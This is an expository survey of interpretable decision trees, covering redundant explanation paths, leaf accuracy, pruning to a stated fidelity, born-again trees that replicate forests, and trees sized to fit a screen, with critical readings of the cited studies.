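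A refused applicant is more likely to ask what would have changed the outcome. Izza and colleagues show that each minimal answer comes from a path with a different prediction, so software can list them all in polynomial time. If T predicts refusal for a 20-year-old applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 5, the two answers are that T would predict acceptance at age 22 or with an income of 25. The second answer is odd because it lowers the applicant's income, and it is easy to miss when reading down one path.

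The guarantee covers every combination of values, including combinations that never occur, so an explanation may keep a condition that is needed only for combinations no real person has. One of the algorithms in the 2022 paper lets the user add rules that exclude impossible combinations, which can shorten the explanations further.

### How common redundant paths are

In the 2020 study, Izza and colleagues trained trees on 80 public datasets with two programs. Interpretable AI, which is designed to produce trees that people can read, had a depth limit of six. ITI pruned its trees but had no depth limit, and many of them were much deeper. The researchers then checked every path for redundancy. The table gives the averages they report and the results for six of the datasets. "Possible cases" are all combinations of values that the variables can take.

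| Dataset | Interpretable AI: redundant paths | Possible cases on them | ITI: redundant paths | Possible cases on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 32.1% | 20.1% | 46.9% | 37.7% |
| car | 86% | 89% | 65% | 41% |
| mushroom | 80% | 44% | 50% | 31% |
| adult | 33% | 25% | 75% | 91% |
| bank | 5% | 12% | 69% | 64% |
| pendigits | 0% | 0% | 25% | 86% |
| letter | 1% | 0% | 6% | 7% |

Removing the redundancy took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for Interpretable AI and 0.29 seconds for ITI. Training a tree with Interpretable AI took 70 seconds on average.

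Izza and colleagues conclude that some of these trees cannot give users a succinct explanation for the "vast majority" of cases. The figures don't support so strong a claim, because the percentages count possible combinations, not real people or mushrooms. A redundant path that covers 90% of the possible cases might receive 10% of the actual ones, or nearly all of them. The share of paths that are redundant doesn't have this problem, and it shows that redundancy is common even in shallow trees, although it varies widely between datasets.

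The 2022 paper lists 24 trees that other people had published in textbooks, surveys and research papers. Every one has at least one redundant path, and the redundant share ranges from 11% to 80% of a tree's paths. Trees from OSDT and GOSDT, two programs that search for the best small tree, did no better, with 55% to 75% of their paths redundant on four datasets. Making a tree as small as possible evidently does not produce short reasons.

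A single path in a deep tree can also have many correct explanations. In a tree for the coil2000 dataset, one path of length 10 had 39 different minimal sufficient explanations, each with two to four variables. All 39 are correct, but if software displays only one, the viewer cannot see that it was selected from several.

### Leaves that are often wrong

A short rule with no redundant conditions can still be inaccurate. Němeček, Pevný and Mareček (2023), in *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, point out that people tend to read each leaf as a rule, and that some leaves are much less accurate than the tree as a whole. In their example, a tree for the COMPAS data, which record whether defendants reoffended within two years, one leaf predicts that a defendant under 23 with no more than three prior counts will reoffend. This was correct for 66.8% of the training cases that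 reached the leaf and 60% of the test cases. The diagram always shows correctly what the tree predicts for such defendants, but a viewer who takes the rule as a fact about them would be wrong about four in ten of those in the test data.

Ordinary tree learning can easily produce such leaves, because a bad leaf hardly affects the overall error rate if few cases reach it. Němeček and colleagues therefore change the objective. For each leaf, they calculate the share of its cases whose recorded class matches the leaf's prediction, and they define the tree's leaf accuracy as the lowest of these shares:

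leaf accuracy = min over leaves of (correctly classified cases in the leaf / all cases in the leaf)

They then look for the tree with the highest leaf accuracy, subject to a maximum depth of four and at least 50 training cases per leaf. Greedy splitting suits this goal poorly, so they write the whole tree as a mixed-integer optimisation problem and have a solver choose all the tests and predictions together. Each run started from a CART tree and had eight hours on eight processor cores. The solver usually ran out of time long before it could prove its tree was the best.

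On 23 classification datasets, each split into training and test data in ten ways, the new trees' leaf accuracy on test data averaged about 7 percentage points higher than that of CART trees of the same maximum depth. On individual datasets, the new trees ranged from 1.4 points worse to 18.4 points better. The problem was large on the pol dataset, where the CART tree's worst leaf was right on 57.1% of its test cases. According to a poster by Němeček and colleagues, its other leaves ranged from 85.7% to 100%. The new tree's worst leaf was right on 86.5%. However, such figures are uncertain when a leaf holds few test cases. Four correct cases out of seven would give 57.1%, as would eight out of fourteen.

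Improving the worst leaf can lower accuracy elsewhere. On COMPAS, the new tree's overall accuracy was below 65%, compared with almost 67% for CART and more than 68% for XGBoost, a popular method that adds up the predictions of many trees. Němeček and colleagues recover most of the lost accuracy by attaching a separate XGBoost model to each leaf. On average, the combined model was only about one percentage point less accurate than plain XGBoost. But the diagram now shows only the top of the model. The small tree agreed with the attached models on 62.3% of cases on average, so a viewer who follows the diagram gets a different prediction from the combined model's in more than a third of cases. CART trees extended in the same way agreed on 63.5%. If the combined model makes the decisions, the diagram is no longer exact and needs a fidelity score next to it.

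The 2026 journal version has a new title, *Improving the Usefulness of Decision Trees as Explanations*. "Usefulness" is the better word, because a leaf that is right 60% of the time is a valid account of what the tree predicts but is not much use to a judge who wants to know whether a defendant will reoffend.

### What people read into an exact picture

People may also draw conclusions that an explanation does not support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this online with 200 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a model that uses seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI), to classify people as at high or low risk of a chronic disease. For 99 participants the model was a decision tree, and for the other 101 it was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements. The researchers chose these transparent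 models so that every explanation would be exact and low fidelity could not be the cause of any misunderstanding.

Each participant saw four explanations in random order. One was the model itself, shown as a tree diagram or as an equation with a table of coefficients. The others were a bar chart of how important each measurement was, a map of the predictions for one person as two measurements varied, and a sentence about a change that would have led to a low-risk prediction. Each explanation came with two statements to mark as true, false or "cannot infer". It gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other. For example, the bar chart shows how much BMI and insulin affect the prediction but not in which direction, so participants could not infer from it whether raising both would raise the predicted risk.

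With all four explanations, participants found it easier to judge the statement that the explanation settled than to recognise that the other statement was left unsettled. They understood the bar chart and the map most easily but also over-interpreted them most often. The model itself and the sentence about a change were harder to understand but less misleading. Participants who over-interpreted an explanation were more confident than those who saw its limits.

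This is mildly encouraging for full diagrams, but it is weak evidence about trees in particular. The finding for "the model itself" covers the tree diagram and the regression equation together. The tree used only three of the seven measurements, so the diagram was small. With one unanswerable statement per explanation, the comparison also depends partly on how tempting each statement was. The study is stronger evidence that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still leave people confidently wrong about the model, because Xuan and colleagues used only exact explanations.

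### Drawings that also show the data

A standard diagram shows the same path for an applicant with an income of 30.1 and one with an income of 80. It also doesn't show how many training cases each leaf is based on, which may be 110 for one leaf and 10 for another, though some drawings add this information.

dtreeviz is a Python library that Parr and Grover, in *How to visualize decision trees*, present as an improvement on the diagrams from scikit-learn and several commercial packages. At each test, it draws a histogram of the tested variable for the training cases that get that far, with a colour for each class and a black wedge at the threshold. A variable has the same axis range wherever it appears, so viewers can see the tree closing in on a narrower region. Each leaf is a pie chart of its classes, and its size reflects the number of training cases in it. This makes small or mixed leaves,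 like the worst ones in the COMPAS and pol trees, visible at a glance, although the shares come from training data and may flatter the tree. The library can also trace one case. It highlights the path and puts an orange wedge at the case's own value in each histogram, which shows how close the case came to going the other way.

*Visualization of Decision Trees based on General Line Coordinates* (Worland, Wagle and Kovalerchuk, 2022) uses shifted paired coordinates to draw each case as a chain of arrows across several two-variable plots placed side by side. A case with the values (1, 2, 3, 2, 5, 1) becomes the points (1, 2), (3, 2) and (5, 1) in three plots. The drawing is lossless, meaning that a viewer can read every plotted value back from it. Coloured rectangles mark regions where the tree has reached a prediction, and grey ones mark regions where the arrows continue to the next plot.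 In a tree for breast cancer data, the first plot shows a score for the uniformity of cell size against a score for the nuclei. If both scores are low, the case ends in a green "benign" rectangle, which contains 200 training cases, all benign. If only the nuclei score is high, it ends in a red "malignant" rectangle, which contains six training cases, four of them malignant.

Worland and colleagues want viewers to notice two things that the usual diagram doesn't show. First, thresholds are partly arbitrary. If no training applicant had an income between 28 and 32, T could have used any threshold in that range without changing any training prediction, but a new applicant with an income of 31 could get a different test result depending on the choice. Second, a tree makes predictions for regions with no training data. Suppose a branch assigns every value up to 2.5 to class 1, but all the training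 cases on it lie between 1.5 and 2.5. A new case with a value of 0.2 gets the same prediction, and it looks just as confident in the diagram.

The extra detail crowds the diagram. When Worland and colleagues drew all 699 breast cancer cases, the lines overlapped so much that they called the picture "not very informative". Moving the plots around helped, and then merging the points within each grey region helped more. But merging the points removes their distances from the thresholds, so the clearest version is no longer lossless.

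The evidence that either drawing helps people is thin. Parr and Grover argue from side-by-side comparisons and their own design trials. For instance, they rejected smoothed curves because these gave very misleading shapes when a node had only one or two cases. Worland and colleagues rely on case studies with real datasets. Both sources argue about what the drawings contain, and the study by Xuan and colleagues is a reason to measure what viewers conclude from them. Both drawings also trace a case's whole path, including any redundant tests.

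### When the tree is retrained

A full diagram is exact only for the tree it was drawn from, and organisations retrain their trees as new data arrive. The new tree may make mostly the same predictions for different apparent reasons. In the "x₁ or x₂" example, a slightly different sample could lead the algorithm to test x₂ first. Every prediction would stay the same, but for an applicant with both a home and a guarantor, the diagram would now show the guarantor as the reason for acceptance instead of the home.

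*Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (Suzuki, August 2026), a conference paper, proposes ways to measure and limit such changes. Suzuki represents the explanation for a case as a box, with a lower and an upper bound on each variable that the case's path tests. The simplest measure is the number of variables that appear in only one of the two explanations, divided by the total number of variables. For the applicant with a home and a guarantor it is 2/2 = 1, the maximum, though no prediction has changed. Other measures use how far the bounds move, in standard deviations of each variable. If the standard deviations are 20 for income and 10 for age, retraining might move T's income threshold from 30 to 32 and its age threshold from 21 to 23. For applicants above both thresholds before and after, the average absolute change over the six bounds would then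 be (2/20 + 2/10) / 6 = 0.05.

The proposed learning algorithm grows a tree greedily, as CART does, but scores each possible split by the usual improvement in prediction plus λ times the reduction in explanation change. The user sets the weight λ. By default, the second term counts only cases that the old tree predicted correctly, since there is little reason to preserve the explanation of a mistake.

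Suzuki tested this on ten datasets, five for predicting classes and five for predicting numbers. Suzuki trained the old tree on 500 cases and the new one on 1,000, including the original 500, and repeated each experiment 100 times with different random splits. With a small λ, the new trees improved on the old ones about as much as ordinary CART trees did, and their explanations changed less. Increasing λ made the explanations more stable but reduced the improvement in prediction. Penalising movements of the bounds also tended to preserve correct predictions, while penalising only changes in the set of variables did so less often. Training took at most about twice as long as with CART.

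In a second experiment, with 1,000 old cases and 2,000 in all, Suzuki compared the new algorithm with VFDT and HAT, two incremental methods that grow a tree by adding branches to its old version. The incremental methods gave less stable explanations in an example with spam emails, where the squared change in the bounds was 13.23 for VFDT and 18.83 for HAT, compared with 2.35 for the new algorithm and 4.17 for CART. Most of the added branches tested variables that the old trees had not used, so they put new conditions into the old explanations.

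These measures treat the whole path as the explanation, including any redundant conditions. When the order of the tests changes in the "x₁ or x₂" tree, the path for someone with only a guarantor shrinks from two conditions to one, and the first measure records a change of 1/2. The minimal sufficient explanation, x₂ = 1, is the same in both trees, so a penalty on changes to minimal explanations would not count this change, though it would take more computation. Suzuki leaves it to future user studies to find out how much stable explanations matter in practice.

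## A tree pruned to a stated accuracy

When a tree is too large to show in full, one can cut branches off it and tell the viewer how often the smaller tree still gives the same prediction. Bohanec and Bratko (1994), in *Trading Accuracy for Simplicity in Decision Trees*, worked out how to keep as few leaves as possible for a given rate of agreement. Most pruning is instead meant to make the tree predict better.

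### Pruning to explain

Bohanec and Bratko start with a tree that they assume is completely correct but too large. The "accuracy" of a pruned version is therefore its fidelity to the full tree. Users of decision-support software prompted the work by asking to see the rules behind a decision at several levels of detail.

Bohanec and Bratko's main example is a chess ending in which White has a king and a rook, Black has only a king, and it is White's turn. A position is illegal if Black's king is under attack. A tree with 11 leaves correctly classifies all 64³ = 262,144 ways of placing the three pieces. The table compares it with three pruned versions. The percentages for four and five leaves are theirs, and the other figures follow from the rules of the ending.

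| Leaves | Placements classified differently | Agreement with the full tree |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 1,120 | 99.57% |
| 4 | 4,060 | 98.45% |
| 1 | 86,976 | 66.8% |

The four-leaf tree predicts "illegal" if the kings are next to each other or if the rook is on the same file or rank as Black's king. The five-leaf tree also tests whether White's king and rook are on the same square. Bohanec and Bratko conclude that these few tests convey the concept almost completely, because the other 12 nodes of the full tree account for less than 0.5% of its accuracy.

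However, the remaining 1,120 errors are all positions in which White's king stands between the rook and Black's king, blocking the attack and making the position legal. The five-leaf tree gets every such position wrong. Someone who learned the rule from it would be right 99.57% of the time but would not know that a king can block a rook. A stated accuracy should therefore come with a description of the cases the tree gets wrong because of pruning, which software can easily produce from the branches it cut.

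### The best pruned tree of each size

Trying every pruned version is impractical. A complete binary tree with 64 leaves has about 210 billion of them. Bohanec and Bratko's algorithm, OPT, instead finds the best versions of small subtrees and combines them:

1. For each test in the tree, count the cases whose prediction would change if one pruned the tree at that point.
2. Start with the lowest tests. For each one, list the possible savings in leaves and the number of changed predictions each saving would cost.
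3. Move up to the next test and combine the lists from its branches. If several combinations save the same number of leaves, keep the one that changes the fewest predictions.
4. Add the option of cutting at this test itself, which leaves a single leaf.
5. Repeat until the list for the root is complete. It contains the best pruned tree of every possible size, so the user can pick the smallest one that reaches the required accuracy.

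In the bank's tree T, cutting the debt test changes the prediction for 30 of the 200 applicants, and cutting the age test changes it for 10. Either cut removes one leaf, so OPT cuts the age test because that changes fewer predictions. Removing two leaves requires both cuts, which together change 40 predictions and produce the one-test tree R. Cutting at the root leaves a tree that accepts everyone and changes 60 predictions.

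| Leaves | Tests removed | Predictions changed | Agreement with T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | Age | 10 | 95% |
| 2 | Age and debt (tree R) | 40 | 80% |
| 1 | All | 60 | 70% |

A bank that requires 90% agreement would show the three-leaf tree. R qualifies only if the requirement is 80% or lower.

Step 3 works because a cut in one branch never affects the errors in another. The running time grows with the square of the number of leaves, but it was already fast enough in 1994, when an ordinary PC took 0.13 seconds for a tree with 80 leaves.

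OPT must keep a list for each subtree because the best small tree is not always a pruned version of the best larger one. One of Bohanec and Bratko's examples is a tree with 15 leaves that classifies 18 cases. Its best 13-leaf version lacks a branch that its best 12-leaf version keeps, and the 12-leaf version instead cuts a bigger branch elsewhere. A greedy method that only removes branches cannot find both. If the required accuracy is 75%, OPT's tree has six leaves in this example and the greedy method's tree has seven.

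The greedy method usually does almost as well as OPT. It matched OPT exactly on 67 of 100 randomly generated problems with three variables. On the other 33, it was less accurate at some sizes, by up to 11 percentage points.

How much a tree can shrink depends on how structured its predictions are. Bohanec and Bratko tested this with 534 decision rules that experts had defined for real problems, such as managing staff and planning investments. One group of 39 rules used three variables with three values each and sorted cases into four classes. Pruned trees for these rules needed an average of 10 leaves to agree with the full tree on 90% of cases. Trees for random rules of the same dimensions needed about 20 of a possible 27.

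The chess figures cover every possible placement, so they have no sampling error. But when a tree is learned from a sample, OPT picks the pruned version that scores best on that sample, so its score there will tend to be slightly too high. Testing it on new cases gives a fairer estimate. Bohanec and Bratko did not test whether people understand the pruned trees better, and they left open how much loss of accuracy a viewer can accept.

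### Pruning to predict better

When the purpose of pruning is to remove branches that fit noise, the pruned tree is supposed to differ from the original.

Reduced-error pruning simplifies a decision tree using a validation set of cases with known outcomes that were not used to grow the tree. Riddle (1999) gives the steps in lecture notes. The method tries pruning the tree at each test, and allows a cut only if accuracy on the validation set does not fall. It makes the cut that improves accuracy most, and repeats this until any further cut would lower accuracy.

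Suppose the validation set for T contains 20 low-income applicants with small debts, of whom 12 defaulted. T accepts all 20 and is wrong about 12. A leaf that refuses them is wrong about only 8, so the method removes the debt test. This changes 30 of the predictions for the 200 applicants above, so the pruned tree agrees with T on 85% of them. The pruned tree makes fewer errors than T on the validation set, but it describes T less accurately than the three-leaf tree that OPT finds, which agrees with T on 95%.

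Cost-complexity pruning, which belongs to the CART system, adds a penalty α for each leaf to the tree's error rate and looks for the pruned tree with the lowest total:

total cost = error rate + α × number of leaves

The tree stays large when α is small, and the method cuts more as α grows. Cutting at a given test becomes worthwhile when α reaches the increase in the error rate divided by the reduction in the number of leaves.

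This method can skip sizes that a viewer might want. If "error" means disagreement with T, the total costs of the four trees in the last table are 4α, 0.05 + 3α, 0.20 + 2α and 0.30 + α. The full tree has the lowest total cost up to α = 0.05, the three-leaf tree from there to 0.125, and the one-leaf tree above that, so no value of α selects R. Bohanec and Bratko found the same problem in a 15-leaf example, where the original CART procedure produces no tree with 5 to 11 leaves. A user who requires 75% accuracy therefore has to accept 12 leaves, although OPT reaches that accuracy with 6. They expected the gaps to matter little for noisy data, since accuracy on new cases usually changes very little near its maximum.

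If the bank starts making its decisions with the pruned tree, the diagram of that tree is exact. The diagram can be inaccurate when the bank prunes T to remove splits that fit noise, shows the pruned tree, and continues to decide with T.

### Branches that fit noise

Pruning meant to remove branches that fit noise often leaves many unnecessary ones. In *The Effects of Training Set Size on Decision Tree Complexity* (1997), Oates and Jensen tested five pruning methods on 19 public datasets and found that pruned trees often keep growing in proportion to the training data after their accuracy has stopped improving.

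Oates and Jensen used ten-fold cross-validation and, within each fold, trained trees on 5% of the available cases, then 10%, and so on up to 100%. For each dataset, they looked for the training-set size at which accuracy came within about one percentage point of its level with all the data. With the default pruning method of C4.5, a standard tree-learning program, 16 of the 19 datasets reached that accuracy early. In all 16, the trees kept growing significantly as more cases were added. Trees trained only up to that size were on average 38% smaller than trees trained on all the cases, and Oates and Jensen reported an average loss of accuracy of less than 0.2 percentage points. The smaller trees were more accurate on eight of the 16 datasets and less accurate on the rest.

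The loss of accuracy is small partly because the design picks the point where accuracy is already close to its final level. The design does not explain the growth in size, but random mistakes in the records could. If 10% of the recorded answers are wrong, 1,000 cases contain about 100 mistakes and 10,000 contain about 1,000. A tree that grows until its leaves are pure needs extra leaves to fit these mistakes. Pruning ought to remove those leaves, but the more branches a tree has, the more of them will look useful by chance. Oates and Jensen found that reduced-error pruning became more biased as the tree grew and as the validation set shrank.

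They compared accuracy, so their results do not show how often the large and small trees agreed. A faithful picture of the large tree has to include the branches that affect many cases, even if they only fit noise, and viewers may mistake those branches for real patterns. It is often better to use the small tree instead, because it is almost as accurate and its diagram is exact. Bohanec and Bratko's method makes most sense for a tree that people have good reason to keep.

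### Comparing two trees leaf by leaf

Software can calculate the agreement between two trees from the trees themselves, without running either on any cases. It takes every pair of leaves, one from each tree, and finds the overlap of the boxes that the two leaves cover. For each variable, the overlap runs from the higher of the two lower limits to the lower of the two upper limits. If this leaves no possible values for some variable, the overlap is empty and the software discards the pair. Each tree makes a constant prediction within each remaining region, so one comparison is enough for all the cases in it.

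T has four leaves and R has two, which makes eight pairs. Four are empty, because an income cannot be both up to 30 and above 30. The others are:

| Region | Share of applicants | Prediction of T | Prediction of R | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income up to 30, debt above 10 | 25% | refuse | refuse | 0% |
| Income up to 30, debt up to 10 | 15% | accept | refuse | 15% |
| Income above 30, age up to 21 | 5% | refuse | accept | 5% |
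| Income above 30, age above 21 | 55% | accept | accept | 0% |

The disagreement rate is 15% + 5% = 20%, the same as the earlier count of 40 applicants in 200. The comparison also shows who the 40 are and proves that T and R agree about everyone else.

R is a pruned version of T, so each leaf of T lies inside one leaf of R. Without this relationship, the leaves of two trees generally overlap only partly. If retraining produced a one-test tree with a threshold of 32 instead of 30, comparing it with T would give six regions. One region contains people over 21 with incomes above 30 and up to 32, whom T accepts and the new tree refuses. A test on the 200 applicants would miss this difference if none of them were in that region.

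The comparison is fast because the number of pairs of leaves is the product of the two trees' leaf counts, so the time is polynomial in the size of the trees. Two trees with 1,000 leaves each have a million pairs, and with 20 variables the software needs at most 20 million interval checks, which is little work for a modern computer. Vidal and Ferry note in their July 2026 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, that the same inspection of leaves tests whether two trees are equivalent.

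Random forests are much harder, because each region of constant prediction is an overlap of one leaf from every tree. A forest of 100 trees with eight leaves each has 8¹⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number. Most are empty, but no known method can quickly separate the empty ones from the rest for every forest.

### The choice of weights

The leaf comparison lists exactly the regions where two trees disagree, but turning the list into a percentage requires a weight for each region. T and R disagree on 20% of the bank's real applicants and about 9% of the artificial applicants described earlier, whose incomes, debts and ages are evenly spread. If every region counts equally, the figure is 50%, because the trees' predictions differ in two of the four. Weighting by volume is impossible without an upper limit on income, because some of the regions are infinitely large.

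The chess ending shows how much the choice of positions can affect measured agreement. Over all 262,144 placements, a one-leaf tree that always predicts "legal" agrees with the full tree on 66.8%. Positions from games played by the rules are all legal, so the one-leaf tree would agree with the full tree on every one of them, even though it contains nothing about the rules of chess.

To describe how a model treats the people it is used on, the natural weight for each region is its share of that population. If some mistakes matter more than others, one can also weight each region by the consequences, such as the total value of the loans in dispute. These weights usually have to be estimated from a sample, so the percentage has a sampling error even though the list of regions is exact. The percentage depends on the weights unless there is no disagreement in any region.

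### Replacements that match everywhere

One can also require a replacement to match the original's prediction for every possible case. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) describes a method that does this for forests. It builds the smallest single tree that makes exactly the same predictions as the whole forest. The term "born-again trees" comes from Breiman and Shang, who in 1996 trained a single tree on data generated with a forest, but their tree only approximated the forest's predictions.

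The method first collects every threshold the forest uses for each variable. These thresholds divide the space of possible cases into a grid of cells, and the forest's prediction is constant inside each cell. With three variables and nine thresholds for each, there are 10³ = 1,000 cells. A region is a rectangular block of neighbouring cells, and this grid has 55³ = 166,375 regions.

For each region, the algorithm works out the depth of the shallowest tree that reproduces the forest there. If all the cells in the region have the same prediction, a single leaf is enough and the depth is 0. Otherwise the tree has to split the region at some threshold, and the best achievable depth is

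depth(region) = the minimum over all possible splits of 1 + max(depth(left part), depth(right part))

The algorithm stores each answer because the same region comes up in many splits. As a threshold moves to the right, the left part grows and the tree it needs never gets shallower, while the right part shrinks and the tree it needs never gets deeper. The best threshold is where the two depths meet, and the algorithm finds it by repeatedly halving the range, which lets it skip many splits. A variant minimises the number of leaves instead of the depth, but it cannot use this shortcut and takes longer.

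Vidal and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, and so is checking whether a given tree matches a forest. They build a forest from a logic puzzle with k conditions. Each of k trees predicts "true" when its condition is met, and another k − 1 trees always predict "false", so the majority is "true" only if all k conditions hold at once. Checking whether this forest matches a single leaf that predicts "false" therefore settles whether the puzzle has a solution, a classic NP-hard problem.

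They tested the method on six datasets, using forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each. They first sorted the values of each continuous variable into ten levels. The table gives averages over ten runs for the version that minimises the number of leaves.

| Dataset | Variables | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the exact tree | Leaves after pruning | Time to build the exact tree (seconds) |
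|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9 | 61.1 | 890.1 | 23.1 | 1,381.45 |
| COMPAS | 12 | 46.7 | 37.1 | 11.4 | 0.10 |
| FICO | 17 | 47.3 | 39.2 | 12.0 | 0.23 |
| HTRU2 | 8 | 42.6 | 11.9 | 6.4 | 0.01 |
| Pima diabetes | 8 | 53.7 | 169.7 | 30.7 | 17.95 |
| Seeds | 7 | 55.7 | 214.6 | 14.2 | 5.96 |

For HTRU2, a tree with about 12 leaves makes the same prediction as a ten-tree forest on every input, and it is small enough for a person to read. For the breast cancer data, the smallest tree that matches the forest exactly has 890 leaves, far more than the forest itself, and took 23 minutes to find.

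Much of this size comes from regions that contain no training cases. Some of these regions describe impossible cases, such as a pregnant man, but the forest still makes predictions there and an exact copy has to reproduce them. Vidal and colleagues therefore add a pruning step that removes any split with no training cases on one side. The "after pruning" column gives the results. For example, the breast cancer tree shrinks from 890 leaves to 23.

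The pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest on new cases. Every training case still ends in the same leaf as before, so fidelity on the training data is always 100% and doesn't measure fidelity on new cases. Vidal and colleagues tested trees built to minimise depth by comparing their accuracy on new cases. To three decimals, accuracy was unchanged on four of the datasets. It fell from 95.3% to 94.6% on the breast cancer data and rose from 74.6% to 75.0% on the diabetes data. The pruned tree and the forest must therefore have disagreed about some test cases in those two datasets, and they may have disagreed in the other four as well.

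Computing time grows exponentially with the number of variables, so for larger problems Vidal and colleagues offer a faster method, whose tree still matches exactly but may not be the smallest. The method samples 1,000 cells in a region and, if their predictions differ, makes the most informative split. If the predictions are all the same, an optimisation program either proves that the whole region is uniform or finds a cell with a different prediction, in which case splitting continues. On the six datasets, this took 0.28 seconds on average and gave trees with about 20% more leaves than the minimum. It finished within a minute on a dataset with 50 variables and more than 130,000 cases.

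More recent work relaxes some of the requirements. Vidal and Ferry describe a 2025 method by Emine and colleagues that keeps the model a forest but drops some trees and reweights the rest. It repeatedly searches for a case on which the old and new forests disagree, corrects the weights, and stops when no such case exists. Yajima and Matsui (2026) require the predictions to match only in a plausible region that includes a chosen share of the real data. Akkerman and colleagues (2026) also exclude regions where the original forest's predictions are uncertain, which allows even smaller replacements.

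Restricting the guarantee to plausible cases seems sensible, since few viewers care what a model predicts for an impossible case such as a pregnant man. Leaving out the uncertain regions is riskier when the purpose is explanation, because an applicant rejected by a narrow vote of the forest falls in such a region and has good reason to ask how the decision was made.

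## A tree made to fit one screen

A tree can be sized to fit the available space rather than to meet a required rate of agreement. In 2012, Stiglic and colleagues adapted the tree-learning program C4.5 to adjust its settings until the diagram fits a screen of 1280 by 800 pixels. On 70 datasets, the resulting trees were often as accurate as default C4.5 trees and sometimes more accurate, but the researchers did not check whether the two kinds of tree made the same predictions.

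### How the tuning works

The program, VTJ48, is an extension of J48, the version of C4.5 in the machine-learning software Weka. It works in up to four steps:

1. Find the highest "confidence factor" between 0 and 0.5 at which the diagram fits. This setting controls pruning, and lower values cut more branches. J48 normally uses 0.25.
2. If no value works, allow only two branches per test and repeat the search. By default, a test on a category can have one branch for each value, which makes the diagram wide.
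3. If the tree is still too big, raise the minimum number of training cases per leaf, which starts at 2.
4. If the result has only one or two leaves, turn pruning off and raise the minimum leaf size until the diagram fits.

According to Pentaho's documentation page *J48*, the two-branch option applies only to categorical variables, so the second step does nothing for datasets with only numerical ones, such as letter recognition. The order of the steps is also debatable. *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) varied both settings on one problem and found that the minimum leaf size controlled the size of a J48 tree well, while the confidence factor had less effect. VTJ48 raises the leaf size late, and in big jumps to save time, so it may produce a smaller tree than the screen requires.

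Stiglic and colleagues left accuracy out of the program's criteria to avoid biasing the comparison with J48. If VTJ48 had tried many settings and kept the most accurate tree, it would have had an advantage, because J48 gets only one attempt. Any gain in accuracy is more convincing without that advantage, but nothing prevents the program from displaying a very inaccurate tree.

The tuning doesn't measure agreement with the default tree either. Changing only the confidence factor prunes the same fully grown tree harder, but the later steps can change which tests the program chooses. The result is then a retrained tree, and nobody has counted how many predictions changed. On eight of the 40 general datasets, the default tree left room on the screen and VTJ48 produced a tree with more leaves.

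### The results

The 40 general datasets are standard test problems from a public repository, covering subjects from credit applications to plant diseases. Another 21 datasets describe 1,625 proteins of the bacterium *E. coli* in different ways, and the task is to predict whether a protein is soluble. The last nine contain gene-expression measurements from 1,545 tumour samples, and the task is to tell one type of tumour from the others. Stiglic and colleagues ran ten-fold cross-validation 20 times on each dataset and compared the two methods with the Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences by size.

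| Datasets | Screen-sized trees more accurate | Default trees more accurate | Tied | p for accuracy | p for AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 general | 16 | 21 | 3 | 0.022 | 0.766 |
| 16 of these with two classes | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.320 | not given |
| 30 protein and gene-expression | 20 | 9 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The default trees were significantly more accurate on the general datasets, while the screen-sized trees were on the biological ones. The trees were also compared on AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. AUC did not differ significantly on the general datasets, but the screen-sized trees had a higher AUC on the biological ones.

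A tree ranks cases by the class shares in their leaves, so its AUC can change even when its predictions do not. Suppose one leaf contains nine positive cases and one negative case, and the leaf next to it contains six positive and four negative. Both predict "positive", so merging them changes no prediction. But the AUC for these 20 cases falls from 0.70 to 0.50 because they all now get the same score.

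Provost and Domingos (2003), in *Tree Induction for Probability-Based Ranking*, note that larger trees can give better probabilities even when the extra leaves don't improve accuracy. The biological datasets show the opposite pattern, perhaps because the default trees have many tiny leaves. If a leaf contains two cases and both are positive, J48 gives it a score of 100%. Provost and Domingos found that rankings consistently improved with a simple correction that moves such extreme scores towards the middle. J48 does not apply this correction by default, which may explain some of the screen-sized trees' advantage in AUC.

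The 30 datasets behind the biological result also provide less evidence than 30 independent datasets would. The 21 protein datasets all describe the same proteins, and one of them combines the variables from the other 20. The nine gene-expression datasets share the same tumour samples. The Wilcoxon test assumes independence, so the p-value of 0.002 overstates the evidence. On the gene-expression data alone, the screen-sized trees won on five datasets and lost on four, which is not significant. Each loss was by 0.06 percentage points, about one sample in 1,545.

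### Many classes in a few leaves

On some of the general datasets, the screen-sized trees failed badly. The table shows average leaf counts and accuracies.

| Dataset | Classes | Leaves, default | Leaves, screen-sized | Accuracy, default | Accuracy, screen-sized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| letter | 26 | 1,165.0 | 12.7 | 88.0% | 29.4% |
| vowel | 11 | 126.4 | 10.6 | 80.1% | 43.4% |
| soybean | 19 | 61.3 | 11.0 | 92.0% | 61.5% |
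| optdigits | 10 | 205.5 | 16.1 | 90.5% | 73.9% |
| primary-tumor | 22 | 43.2 | 14.6 | 42.7% | 41.8% |

A tree cannot predict more classes than it has leaves. With 13 leaves, a tree for letter recognition can predict at most 13 of the 26 letters, so if all the letters are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. Even one leaf per class is usually too few, because a leaf covers only one box in the space of possible cases, and real classes rarely fit into one box. The vowel trees had almost as many leaves as classes. With two classes, 11 leaves could provide five or six boxes for each.

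The primary-tumor dataset also has many classes, but its screen-sized trees lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The default trees were already wrong more than half the time, so their extra leaves added little. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that small models tend to be as accurate as complicated ones on noisy problems, where the outcome is partly random even when all the measurements are known. Rudin contrasts these with problems such as recognising a chair in a picture, where the input determines the answer. Letter recognition is much closer to the second type, and the thousand extra leaves made its tree more accurate.

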